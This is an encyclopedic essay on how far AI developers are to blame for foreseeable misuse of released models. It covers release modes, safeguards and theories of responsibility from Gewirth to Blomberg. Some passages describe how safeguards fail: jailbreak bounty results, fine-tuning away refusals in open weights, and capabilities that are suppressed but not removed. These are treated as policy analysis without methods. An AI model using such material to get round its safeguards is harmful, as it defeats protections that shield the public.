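# Responsibility of AI developers for foreseeable misuse of the models they release

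## What a developer releases and what it can change beforehand

A developer that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives a general-purpose tool to people it mostly does not know. Some of them will misuse it, meaning they will use it to do wrongful harm that the developer did not intend. Such misuse is foreseeable when a careful developer could expect that kind of misuse at the time of release, even without knowing the details. Moral philosophers, lawyers and machine-learning researchers have each studied how far the developer is responsible for the harm, and much of their debate depends on how developers build models and release them to the public.

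Suppose a developer has trained a language model that teaches programming and biology well. A student uses it to find out why his program never stops running, and a nurse uses it to revise immunology before an exam. Nearly everyone who has the model benefits from it. But a model that can explain how software encrypts files can also help someone lock a hospital out of its records, and an explanation of how viruses enter cells is of some use to someone who wants to make a virus more harmful. The developer expects a few of its millions of users to ask for such help, but it cannot tell which ones.

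When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that, without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". The company had also tested the underlying model on a step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had explicitly trained it for the task. Anthropic noted that the same ability could help someone malicious design a dangerous virus.

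### From text to a trained model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It consists of a vast array of numbers called weights, which are more or less random at the start of training. A learning algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or part of a word with the actual text, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be slightly better. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing, most of it from the internet. The resulting model can do little except continue a text, but to continue texts about immunology or encryption well, it has to learn a good deal about both. A model intended as a tutor can therefore learn how ransomware works without anyone at the developer deciding that it should.

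Further training turns this raw model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example instructions with good answers, and the model trains on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on human judgements of answers. The reward model scores the main model's output, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to raise the scores. Since about 2025, developers have also heavily used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code, and Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in those fields.

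Safety training belongs to this later stage. It changes what the model tends to do, for example by showing it many harmful requests paired with refusals. It adjusts the same weights that store information about biology and programming, and people understand very little of what those weights mean. A developer therefore cannot find the tutor's information on pathogens and delete it the way an editor cuts a passage from a book.

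### Hosted, restricted and open-weight release

In a hosted release, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and people reach the model through a website or an interface that lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns of use and ask people to prove their age or profession. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that the developer can limit how much each person uses the model and block a user at any time. The developer can also keep training the model after launch. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

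A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access from every user at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, and it restored access on July 1 after the government had lifted the controls. The episode also shows that a host may not know its users' citizenship even though it has their traffic.

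Restricted release gives different people different degrees of access. A developer might give vetted researchers the weights while the public can use the model only through a website. It might also give operators of power grids and banks early access so that they can fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the model. For example, Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

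With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall existing copies or make anyone adopt the new one. Ramakrishnan describes the step as an irreversible gift of all the model's capabilities to the world, including any discovered later. The developer may not know the full extent of those capabilities at release, because a little further training or some extra software around the model often improves its performance a good deal. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's inner workings and test its safety for themselves, which hosted access rarely allows.

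Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total. Small models derived from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on a personal computer. Theft can also defeat a developer's decision to host a model without releasing its weights, since a thief who copies the weights has the same access to them as if the developer had published them.

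### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do when someone competent tries to get it to, and a disposition is what it tends to do when asked. The tutor's ability to explain how a virus enters a cell is a capability, while its tendency to refuse to explain how to make the virus deadlier is a disposition. The two vary separately, so a model may refuse to give a harmful answer it could produce, or try to answer and get it wrong.

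Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call such tendencies propensities, describe a system that is well able to assign staff to tasks but leans towards one gender or age group. Its allocations are poor although its skill is intact. They also give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

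where θ is the model's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a fixes how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and more capability always raises it. For a propensity, the task has a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and the chance is

P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)),

with A chosen so that the peak reaches 1. This curve is a hill, and a model with too little or too much of the tendency fails. In their experiments, measuring capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than measuring either alone. They tested tendencies such as risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They did not test refusal, but it seems to fit the same shape: a tutor that refuses too seldom helps to write the ransomware, and one that refuses too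 often turns the nurse away.

Philosophers use "disposition" more broadly. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) lists marks of a disposition that go back to McKitrick (2003). One is that a disposition produces a typical result in particular circumstances, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. In this sense a capability is a kind of disposition, and *Capabilities* (2024) classifies it as one because it resides in its bearer. A student who has learnt the programming language C++ would keep the capability if she were forbidden to program, and could lose it only through a material change in her brain. The narrower sense of "disposition" is the useful one for AI models, because a developer can change how a model responds to a request while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

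### Data, weights and system

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat limiting what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They argue that alignment depends on context, because the same request may be proper in a classroom and criminal elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as lessons. They want some things, such as detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, prohibited in every context. They identify three places where a developer can impose such a prohibition: the training data, the weights, and the system around the model.

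The developer can change the training data first, by filtering dangerous material out of the corpus, building the corpus from selected sources, or generating synthetic text. For the tutor, this might mean removing papers on enhancing pathogens and keeping those on immunology. The filter has to catch almost everything that gives rise to the capability, and tracing a capability to particular documents is an unsolved research problem. If the model learns the capability anyway, the developer has to pay for another round of training. Deciding what to remove is also hard, because vaccine research needs much of the virology that would help someone synthesise a pathogen.

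The developer can change the model's weights by training it to refuse, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. It can also try to erase the influence of chosen material while preserving the rest, a method called unlearning. In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and trains it to withstand the attacks, though the protection often fails against attacks that the developer did not try. Some researchers find and edit the weights behind a particular prediction, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that such edits often fail to carry over to related cases.

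The surrounding system includes standing instructions that precede every conversation, separate programs that screen requests and answers, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and rules about which tools it may use with which information. Fable 5 relies heavily on screening. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests. It also reported that outsiders offered a reward for finding a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) had not found one in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. These figures come from the company itself, which thinks it is probably impossible to prevent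 universal jailbreaks altogether.

Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without the system built around it and can weaken its refusals with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore regard changes to the training data as the most durable safeguard a developer can apply before an open-weight release. Tampering experiments can test this judgement.

They also distinguish safeguards that suppress a capability from those that remove it. Suppression leaves the capability in the model but makes it harder to draw out. Removal keeps the model from acquiring the capability, or erases it, so that nobody can draw it out later. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, and so does everything in the surrounding system. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the hacking skills that Mythos 5 offers to vetted defenders must also be present in the weights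 behind Fable 5. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove capabilities, though Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge later returns.

It is difficult in practice to tell whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. A capability may remain even when a test fails to elicit it, and current tests often miss capabilities that further training would recover. Even if knowledge has been removed, the model may be able to work it out again from harmless facts. Critics of removal also argue that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove any part of it without damaging the model's general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but argue that making a capability harder to access still stops most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. This is reasonable, but it supports good suppression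 as well as removal, so it does not settle whether a developer has a duty to do one rather than the other.

### Cause, wrong, blame and liability

Suppose a man asks the tutor for help with a program that encrypts other people's files, then uses it to hold a hospital's records to ransom. Someone who calls the developer "responsible" may mean that it contributed to the harm, that it acted wrongly, that it is to blame, or that it must pay. People often treat these as the same claim, but each can be true without the others.

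If the tutor's advice helped cause the attack, the developer contributed to it. The shop that sold the man his laptop contributed too, but few people would conclude that the shop did wrong. A developer can also act wrongly without contributing to any harm, for example if it releases the tutor without tests or safeguards and, by luck, nobody misuses it.

A developer acts wrongly if it releases a model that it ought not to have released in that form. It is culpable if it deserves moral blame, which also depends on what it knew, what it could have found out, and what excuses it has. For example, if an outside laboratory falsified the safety tests, the developer may deserve little blame for releasing a model that it ought to have held back.

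A developer is liable when the law requires it to compensate someone or undergo punishment. In the United States, Ramakrishnan writes, the only form of tort liability (liability to people one has injured) that clearly applies to AI developers today is ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to others. A developer can be morally at fault without being liable for negligence, because negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. For example, if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim under existing doctrine. Under strict liability, which several legal scholars favour for AI, a developer can owe compensation even after taking every reasonable precaution, and so can be liable without being at fault. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence,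 and he compares the rules mostly by how much harm they would prevent and how many benefits they would suppress. A rule chosen on those grounds may be a good one but a poor guide to who deserves blame.

Two questions about the tutor remain. The first is whether knowing that some users will do harm makes the developer culpable when they do. The second is whether training the model to refuse harmful requests meets the same duty as making it unable to fulfil them. There are three main views on the first question. One is that only the person who misuses the model is to blame. Another is that a developer who foresaw the misuse and released the model anyway shares the blame. The third is that the developer's blame depends on how carefully it released the model, given the harm it could expect and the precautions it could have taken.

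## The view that only the person who misuses a model is to blame

The man who used the tutor to write ransomware knew that patients needed the hospital's records. Nobody forced him to attack the hospital, and he could have stopped at any point. The developer had built a tool for students and nurses. People who think he alone is to blame can accept that the developer expected crimes like his. They argue that expecting another person's crime, however confidently, does not make someone responsible for it.

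### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth stated this idea precisely in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981, reprinted in the 1992 collection *Rights*). He imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has a right not to be tortured to death by her son, and nothing can override it. But thousands of people may die if he refuses, and they have a right to life too, so Gewirth had to explain why Abrams would not be violating their rights.

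Gewirth first rejected some familiar explanations. One is that Abrams foresees the deaths but does not intend them. Gewirth replied that industrialists who pollute with poisonous chemicals do not intend anyone to die either, but they are responsible for the deaths because they have good reason to expect them from causes under their control. Another explanation is that Abrams only lets people die, but a bystander who fails to throw a rope to a drowning man he could save is also culpable. Gewirth also thought it was not enough to say that respect for persons comes before good consequences, since it is unclear how Abrams respects the people of the city if he lets them die when he could have saved them.

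Gewirth excuses Abrams because the terrorists have to act before anyone in the city dies. He called this the principle of the intervening action. It applies when something A does, or fails to do, is causally connected with a harm to C. A is not morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth reasoned that B's action is the "more direct or proximate cause" and the sufficient condition of the harm as it actually occurs.

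Gewirth applied the principle to Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. King could foresee violence, since people repeatedly warned him of it, but Gewirth held that the people responsible were the opponents who attacked.

Under the principle, a developer is still responsible for some foreseeable harm. If the tutor gives a nurse the wrong dose of a drug and she relies on it in good faith, the developer is in the same position as the polluters, because nobody who knew of the danger acted in between. Gewirth still wanted Abrams and the authorities to negotiate with the terrorists and search for ways to stop them. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore criticise a developer for doing nothing about misuse, but cannot blame it for the harm that misusers do.

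Gewirth's reason applies less clearly to a developer. Abrams did not supply the bomb, and King did not arm his opponents, but the tutor gave the man part of what he needed. His decision to attack was sufficient only because the tutor already existed, and the release was sufficient only because someone like him was ready to use it, so sufficiency alone does not explain why he, and not the developer, should be blamed. Abrams and King also had strong moral reasons for what they did, and Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, doubts that the principle would give the right answer if Abrams refused a much less important demand.

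### Free choices and causes

A more promising explanation is that the man chose freely. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Class notes from Pomona College describe two cases they used. In the first, someone throws a lighted cigarette into the brush, and as it is dying out, a gust of wind fans it into a forest fire. Hart and Honoré hold that the person who threw the cigarette caused the fire if such wind is normal there. In the second, another person pours gasoline on the brush, and they hold that this second person caused the fire.

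A student in the class asked why Hart and Honoré did not treat a person who pours gasoline on brush the same way as wind, so that the answer would depend on how normal it is for people to do that. The question is relevant to AI because some misuse of a popular model is about as predictable as wind. Hart and Honoré's answer is that a deliberate act differs in kind from a natural event. They wrote that a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the second person means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together.

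Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law, built on their account in 1989. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, explains that he regarded a person's will as the "prime cause of his behaviour". On his account, responsibility passes from the first person to a second if the second is an adult of sound mind who knows what he is doing and whom the first has not put under pressure. Williams granted that scientists can study the causes of human behaviour, and he offered his doctrine only as a rule for assigning responsibility. The House of Lords relied on him and on Hart and Honoré in the case of Kennedy, who had supplied a drug to a man who injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision to take the drug.

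The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish gave a similar explanation in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). When wind fans a cigarette, the fire follows by the laws of nature. A person who adds gasoline acts for his own reasons and could have decided otherwise, so the law does not regard his choice as caused in the way that one event causes another. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, illustrates the resulting rule with two examples. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits the theft, since the drone does not act voluntarily. If Alice pays Peter to take the wallet, Peter's voluntary act comes between her payment and the loss, so under this rule she has not committed theft, though she is guilty as his accomplice. Capps notes that Kadish withheld judgement on whether the argument for the rule succeeds.

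Courts do not consistently apply the rule that a person's free choice relieves those who acted earlier of responsibility for the result. *Novus Actus and Beyond* mentions a suspect who used a hostage as a shield. A police officer fired the fatal shot, and did so freely enough to be liable for negligence, yet the criminal court still held the suspect responsible for the death. In another case, a woman named Wallace poured acid over a former lover, leaving him in constant pain. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and well considered. The Court of Appeal nevertheless left the murder charge to the jury, which was to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder, but the judges had treated foreseeability as relevant even though he had chosen freely,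 which the rule does not allow.

These cases weaken the claim that lawyers already agree on the rule. They are weaker evidence that a developer is to blame for misuse, because the suspect and Wallace had each committed a serious crime before anyone else acted, whereas a developer that releases a tutor has usually broken no law.

### The argument for a model release

Applied to the tutor, the argument runs as follows:

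1. The man who attacked the hospital knew what he was doing and chose to do it freely.
2. His act stood between the release of the tutor and the harm to the patients.
3. If one person's free and informed act stands between someone else's earlier act and a harm, only the person who acted last is to blame for the harm.
4. The developer is therefore not to blame for the harm to the patients, even if it foresaw such attacks.

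The first premise is true of most people who commit crimes with a model. It can be false when the user is a young child or is too ill to understand what he is doing. The second premise is also hard to dispute, because a tutor model does not help lock a hospital out of its records unless someone asks it about ransomware. The third premise is needed to show that the man alone is to blame. The first two show only that he is to blame, which the developer's critics already accept.

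Hart, Honoré and Kadish support the third premise by claiming that nobody else causes a person's free choice. Even if that is true, people can often predict free choices, especially in large numbers. A shopkeeper who leaves the door unlocked every night can expect a burglary sooner or later, although every burglar will have chosen freely. A choice that nobody else caused may therefore be as foreseeable as a gust of wind, and defenders of the argument still have to explain why foreseeing it should not bring blame.

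An essay in *Philosopher's Corner*, a series from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, tries to give such a reason. The author, an intern there, argues that responsibility for an act comes in a fixed amount. Any share of responsibility for the bombing given to Abrams would therefore reduce the terrorists' share, and they must bear all of it. The author allows blame to pass back to an earlier person only if that person used coercion, and points out that this gives a clear place to stop, whereas a rule that counts some of the later acts in a chain but not others would be arbitrary.

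The essay is right that blaming a developer should not become an excuse for the criminal. But blame does not seem to come in a fixed amount, so two people can each deserve full blame for something they did together. When Alice pays Peter to steal the wallet, the law treats both as guilty of theft, and her payment does not lessen his guilt. A person who blames the tutor's developer can therefore still hold the man fully responsible for attacking the hospital.

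### Makers of general tools

Makers of general tools could not operate if they had to answer for everything their customers did. This is the best practical argument for the view, and it does not depend on free will. A phone company knows that some kidnappers will use its phones to demand ransoms, and a car maker knows that some bank robbers will escape in its cars. Neither can question every customer about their plans. If they had to pay for all those crimes, they might stop selling to the public, which would hurt honest customers far more than criminals.

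Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, finds the same concern behind the criminal law. If people had to worry that their lawful acts might lead to culpable acts by others, he writes, the effect would be "an undesirable insecurity in the conduct of ordinary affairs". The concern is stronger for language models than for cars, because people use language models for so many things and a harmful request can look exactly like a harmless one.

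Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this case in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), a response to a lawsuit against OpenAI by the widow of one of the victims. The gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about certain guns, when the student union was crowded, and what kinds of mass shooting received attention. Brown argues that the chatbot gave neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal an intent to kill, since a hunter might ask about guns and someone working to prevent shootings might ask about past ones. The gunman also talked to ChatGPT about homework, exercise and his hair, and he may have asked the troubling questions in separate conversations.

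Brown also writes that if companies were liable for such a crime, they could train their models to refuse questions about guns or shootings, but this would make the models less useful to people with good reasons to ask. They could also report suspicious users, but she expects they would report anyone who asked about guns, mental health or historical violence. The police would then spend time on useless reports, and some innocent people would have frightening or dangerous encounters with officers.

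Most of Brown's argument concerns whether OpenAI could have recognised the danger and the downsides of being more suspicious. The principle of the intervening action would excuse the company even if the gunman had announced his plan in the first message, because he would still have acted freely. Brown's argument supports the narrower conclusion that a company is not to blame for missing a danger that ordinary questions did not reveal. The widow alleges in her lawsuit that the conversations as a whole did reveal it, so the two sides disagree partly about the facts.

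Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, accepts another part of the view. In *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026), he argues that people should answer for the choices they control. Model developers control training and release, product builders control what a system may do and which data it can reach, and users control deliberate misuse. Likewise, he says, the owner of a fraudulent website built with Drupal is responsible for it, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the owner used its code. The project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, because it controls that.

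Buytaert therefore assigns responsibility for deliberate misuse to the user, as Gewirth would, but he also wants developers to have obligations over testing and release. He allows that several people may be responsible for the same incident because each had a chance to prevent it. He also recognises that if an open-weight model made mass killing much easier, its release might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. On his principle, a developer that released such a model anyway would seem to share responsibility for any killings a user carried out with it.

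The argument about general tools shows that a maker cannot answer for every customer, but it might still answer for some. A car maker that owes nothing to the victims of bank robbers who use its cars could still deserve blame for fitting locks that any thief can open. Kadish examined the worry about lawful business at length and concluded that it does not rule out a general principle of liability for reckless help. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A phone company takes a risk that kidnappers will use its phones, but the good that phones do justifies that risk.

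Practical arguments of this kind also bear more on liability than on blame. The CEI essay connects Gewirth's principle with the legal safe harbours that protect websites when their users infringe copyright. A legislature can grant such protection because it wants websites to exist, without deciding that their owners are always blameless. Kadish did not recommend extending the criminal law to reckless helpers, because he had doubts about how American criminal justice works in practice. Those doubts are a reason not to prosecute the helpers, but they do not show that the helpers did nothing wrong.

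### Sellers who know and makers who advertise

Suppose a man tells a small software company that he wants to lock a hospital out of its records, and the company sells him a model suited to the job. A second company advertises its model to criminals as a good tool for writing ransomware. The buyers in both cases act knowingly and freely, so under Gewirth's principle, as he worded it, neither company would be responsible for the attacks, a conclusion very few people would accept.

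Defenders of the view reply that these companies are accomplices. The company that heard the plan knowingly helped with a crime, and the company that advertised to criminals intended to help with crimes. An ordinary developer does neither, since it knows of no particular attack and would prefer that none took place. This reply is consistent with Hart and Honoré, whose rule does not protect people who act in concert, and with Williams, who held that the last person to choose freely shares responsibility with his accomplices.

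Lawmakers and courts disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make someone an accomplice. In *People v. Beeman*, a Californian case that Kadish describes, there was evidence that the defendant had told two men about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home, knowing that they planned to burgle it. The state's supreme court reversed his conviction because the jury could convict him without finding that he wanted to help the burglary succeed. Capps reports that Missouri also requires a purpose of promoting the crime, whereas Washington state requires only knowledge that one's act will promote or facilitate it. Under a rule that requires purpose, the company that heard the man's plan could escape conviction if it cared only about the sale. Kadish notes that the main argument for this rule is again that it protects lawful business. Morally, Washington's rule seems closer to the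 truth, because indifference to a hospital's patients is a poor excuse for helping someone attack them.

If the reply is right, the third premise of the argument is false as it stands. A man who tells the company his plan acts just as freely as a man who keeps it to himself, so if the company is to blame only in the first case, the difference must lie in what it knew. Defenders of the premise therefore have to add an exception for earlier people who knew of the crime or intended it. The company that advertised to criminals is also to blame, even though it may not know the name or plans of a single customer, so a developer cannot be innocent merely because it does not know which of its users will do harm.

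The reply also separates blame from causation. As the law is usually understood, Alice is guilty of the theft even though Peter's choice means that she doesn't count as the one who committed it. Crooked Timber's *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (2005) records the philosopher Jimmy Doyle taking a similar position about morality in a debate over the 2005 London bombings. He denied that one person can cause another's free act, but he thought that "we are responsible for more than we cause". His examples include tempting, inciting and predictably enraging someone. The last comes close to blame for foresight alone, because a person can predictably enrage someone without wanting him to become violent.

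Defenders can still argue that someone who acted earlier shares the blame only if they intended the crime or knew of that particular crime, and that a general expectation of misuse is not enough. An example from Kadish tests this position. An employee who is ill in bed wants some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar. He neither wants a burglary nor knows there will be one, but he is aware of a substantial risk and thinks the papers are worth that risk. The burglar later returns and steals the cash.

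Because the employee was only reckless, the ordinary law of complicity would not make him guilty of the burglary. Most people would probably still think he was partly responsible for it. Kadish concluded that the law's reluctance to convict people like him ultimately rests on an ethic of individualism, which holds that people are generally not responsible for what others do. He thought this ethic was deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". A developer that expects misuse but doesn't want it is like the employee in that it accepts a risk of crime for the sake of something else. But it usually has better reasons for taking the risk, and unlike him, it has not helped someone it knows to be a criminal.

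## The view that a developer who foresaw misuse shares the blame

Kadish's employee seems partly to blame for a burglary he neither wanted nor committed, and the second view of the developer's blame builds on that reaction. Its defenders say that the man who attacked the hospital is fully to blame and that the tutor's developer is also to blame, though usually less. They have to explain how anyone can be to blame for what another person freely chose, and then whether this holds for someone who never wanted the harm.

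### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, addresses the first problem with a story loosely based on *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will then kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone.

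Blomberg compares this with a second case, in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself and again has an 80% chance of killing him. He argues that Stringer is equally to blame in both. In each case Stringer directly controls only the movement of his own body, and he cannot control the bullet after he fires or Omar after he speaks. So if he can be to blame for the result of firing, he can also be to blame for the result of speaking.

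The argument has two stages. Blomberg first gives seven conditions that together are enough to make someone blameworthy for something they do directly. Stringer meets all of them when he speaks to Omar, and the developer of the tutor meets most of them when it releases the model.

| Condition | Stringer tells Omar the truth | The developer releases the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control over the act | Yes | Yes |
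| Awareness of what one is doing | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness of its moral significance | Yes | Yes, if it foresees misuse |
| Ability to feel and understand guilt, indignation and the like | Yes | Yes for its staff |
| Motives that do not come from manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| The act is morally wrong | Yes | Open to dispute |
| The act shows ill will, indifference or lack of concern | Yes, ill will | Perhaps indifference |

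A company may have no feelings of its own. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) treats corporations as groups of moral agents rather than as moral agents themselves, so the fourth condition applies to the people who approved the release.

In the second stage, Blomberg extends blame from the act to its results. Someone may be to blame for an act partly because they intended it to lead to some outcome and foresaw that it probably would. If it then does so in roughly the way they expected, they are to blame for the outcome too. Stringer is therefore to blame for the killing. The developer does not meet this condition as Blomberg words it, because it does not intend anyone to attack a hospital.

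Hart and Honoré would object that no one causes another person's free choice. Blomberg replies with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the only antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, Stringer has still caused the death. Likewise, Stringer's words can cause a killing even if it is up to Omar whether they do. Blomberg also points out that many people would blame Stringer if he had tricked Omar with forged evidence against an innocent Mouzone. Stringer could predict Omar's reaction just as well if he told the truth.

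Other critics argue that when a chain of events depends on other people's free choices, it is too easily broken for the person who started it to be blamed for the result. For example, Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg accepts that this fragility often makes the result harder to predict, but he thinks it matters only for that reason. A killer who used a very delicate contraption, knowing that it would work, would be as guilty as one who used a gun.

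Blomberg assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers reject this and would blame a developer only for its decision to release the tutor. On their view, two developers that knowingly took the same risk would deserve the same blame, even if criminals misused only one of the models. Even so, the developer could still deserve blame for taking the risk.

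### Foresight without intention

Blomberg adapted his principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, whose version requires that a person foresaw the outcome, but not that they intended it. On her version, the developer could be responsible for an attack it foresaw but did not intend, and whether it deserved blame would depend on whether the release was wrong and showed a lack of concern. Blomberg chose a case in which the outcome was intended because he thought it gave his thesis the most intuitive support. He adds that someone who brings about another person's free wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence is also to blame for it, but not fully. He compares this with a drunk driver who kills pedestrians and is to blame for their deaths, but would be more to blame if he had got drunk in order to kill them.

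The doctrine of double effect gives one account of why intention matters. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, an act with a good effect and a bad one is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the person achieves the good one.
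4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example contrasts two pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill some people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians in a raid meant to frighten their government into surrender. The doctrine may permit the first raid but not the second, because the second pilot's plan works only if the civilians die, while the first pilot would be glad if they all survived.

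The tutor's developer resembles the first pilot. It intends to help students and nurses, and they would learn just as much if nobody ever attacked a hospital. A company that depended on subscriptions from ransomware gangs would be different, because it would need their crimes to stay in business. But the tutor's developer has met only the first three conditions. It must still show that the good its release does is worth the harm it expects, and a lack of harmful intent doesn't show that. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that soldiers must also try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee, and accept some sacrifice to do so. Under a similar requirement, a developer could not release the tutor without safeguards merely because the benefits were large.

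Many philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect, often because they doubt that a person's intentions affect whether an act is permissible. If they are right, the developer's good intentions do not help justify the release. Supporters and critics of the doctrine can agree that knowingly causing harm without a good enough reason is wrong, and the view that a developer who foresaw misuse shares the blame rests only on that principle.

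### Blame along a chain of people

Blomberg rejects the CEI essay's idea that blame comes in a fixed amount, calling it the "pie model". If that were true, the man who attacked the hospital could halve his guilt by recruiting a partner. Compensation does have a fixed total. A hospital that lost a million dollars should recover a million, so whatever one wrongdoer pays reduces what the others owe. But blame depends on what each person intended, foresaw and cared about, none of which changes when someone else is also guilty.

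It also follows that two people can deserve different amounts of blame for the same act. If Omar kills Mouzone with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the cruelty. Likewise, a developer that could expect students to cheat with its AI tutor, but had no reason to expect anyone to use it in a massacre, would not be to blame for the massacre.

A more modest idea is that responsibility weakens with each free choice between an act and the harm. Some philosophers of war have used it to explain why civilians who make weapons are not legitimate targets, since officers and soldiers must make choices before anyone fires the weapons. It would also reduce a developer's responsibility if, for example, one company built a product on the tutor, a customer used the product to write ransomware, and a third person bought the ransomware and attacked the hospital.

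Critics of the idea that responsibility weakens with each intervening choice imagine ten people who find a small fire in a house, know the owner is trapped inside, and decide to make the fire bigger. If they stand in a line and pass logs to the person nearest the flames, the idea implies that the person at the back is the least responsible for the owner's death. If they stand in a circle around the fire and each throw logs on it, all ten are equally responsible, although only their positions have changed. It is hard to believe that joining the back of a line could make someone less guilty.

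A defender of the idea could make an exception for people who carry out a plan together. The critics respond with the case of a man who tells the Nazi authorities where a Jewish woman is hiding. A clerk, several officers and the staff of a concentration camp all act before she dies. The informer takes no part in the raid, yet few people would think the others' choices made him less responsible for her death.

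Why does distance seem to matter, then? The critics suggest that people further back usually know less. A shop assistant who sells a gun to a stranger has little reason to expect a robbery, whereas a friend who lends one for a robbery knows exactly what it is for. Each further choice can also make the harm less likely. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, sets out the arithmetic. If the first person's act raises the chance of a second person's act by n₁, and the second act raises the chance of harm by n₂, the first act adds a risk of

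n₁ × n₂,

which is less than n₂ whenever n₁ is below 100%. For example, a release that adds a 10% chance of an attack, where the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, adds a 5% risk of harm.

The first person in a chain of actions sometimes creates more risk than the person who directly causes the harm. Bazargan-Forward gives an example that can be adapted to a model release. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of helping a skilled attacker, who succeeds 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of helping a clumsy one, who succeeds 5% of the time. The release carries about a 90% risk of a successful attack, while the clumsy attacker's act carries only a 5% risk. So the number of people in the chain is a poor guide to how dangerous the first step was.

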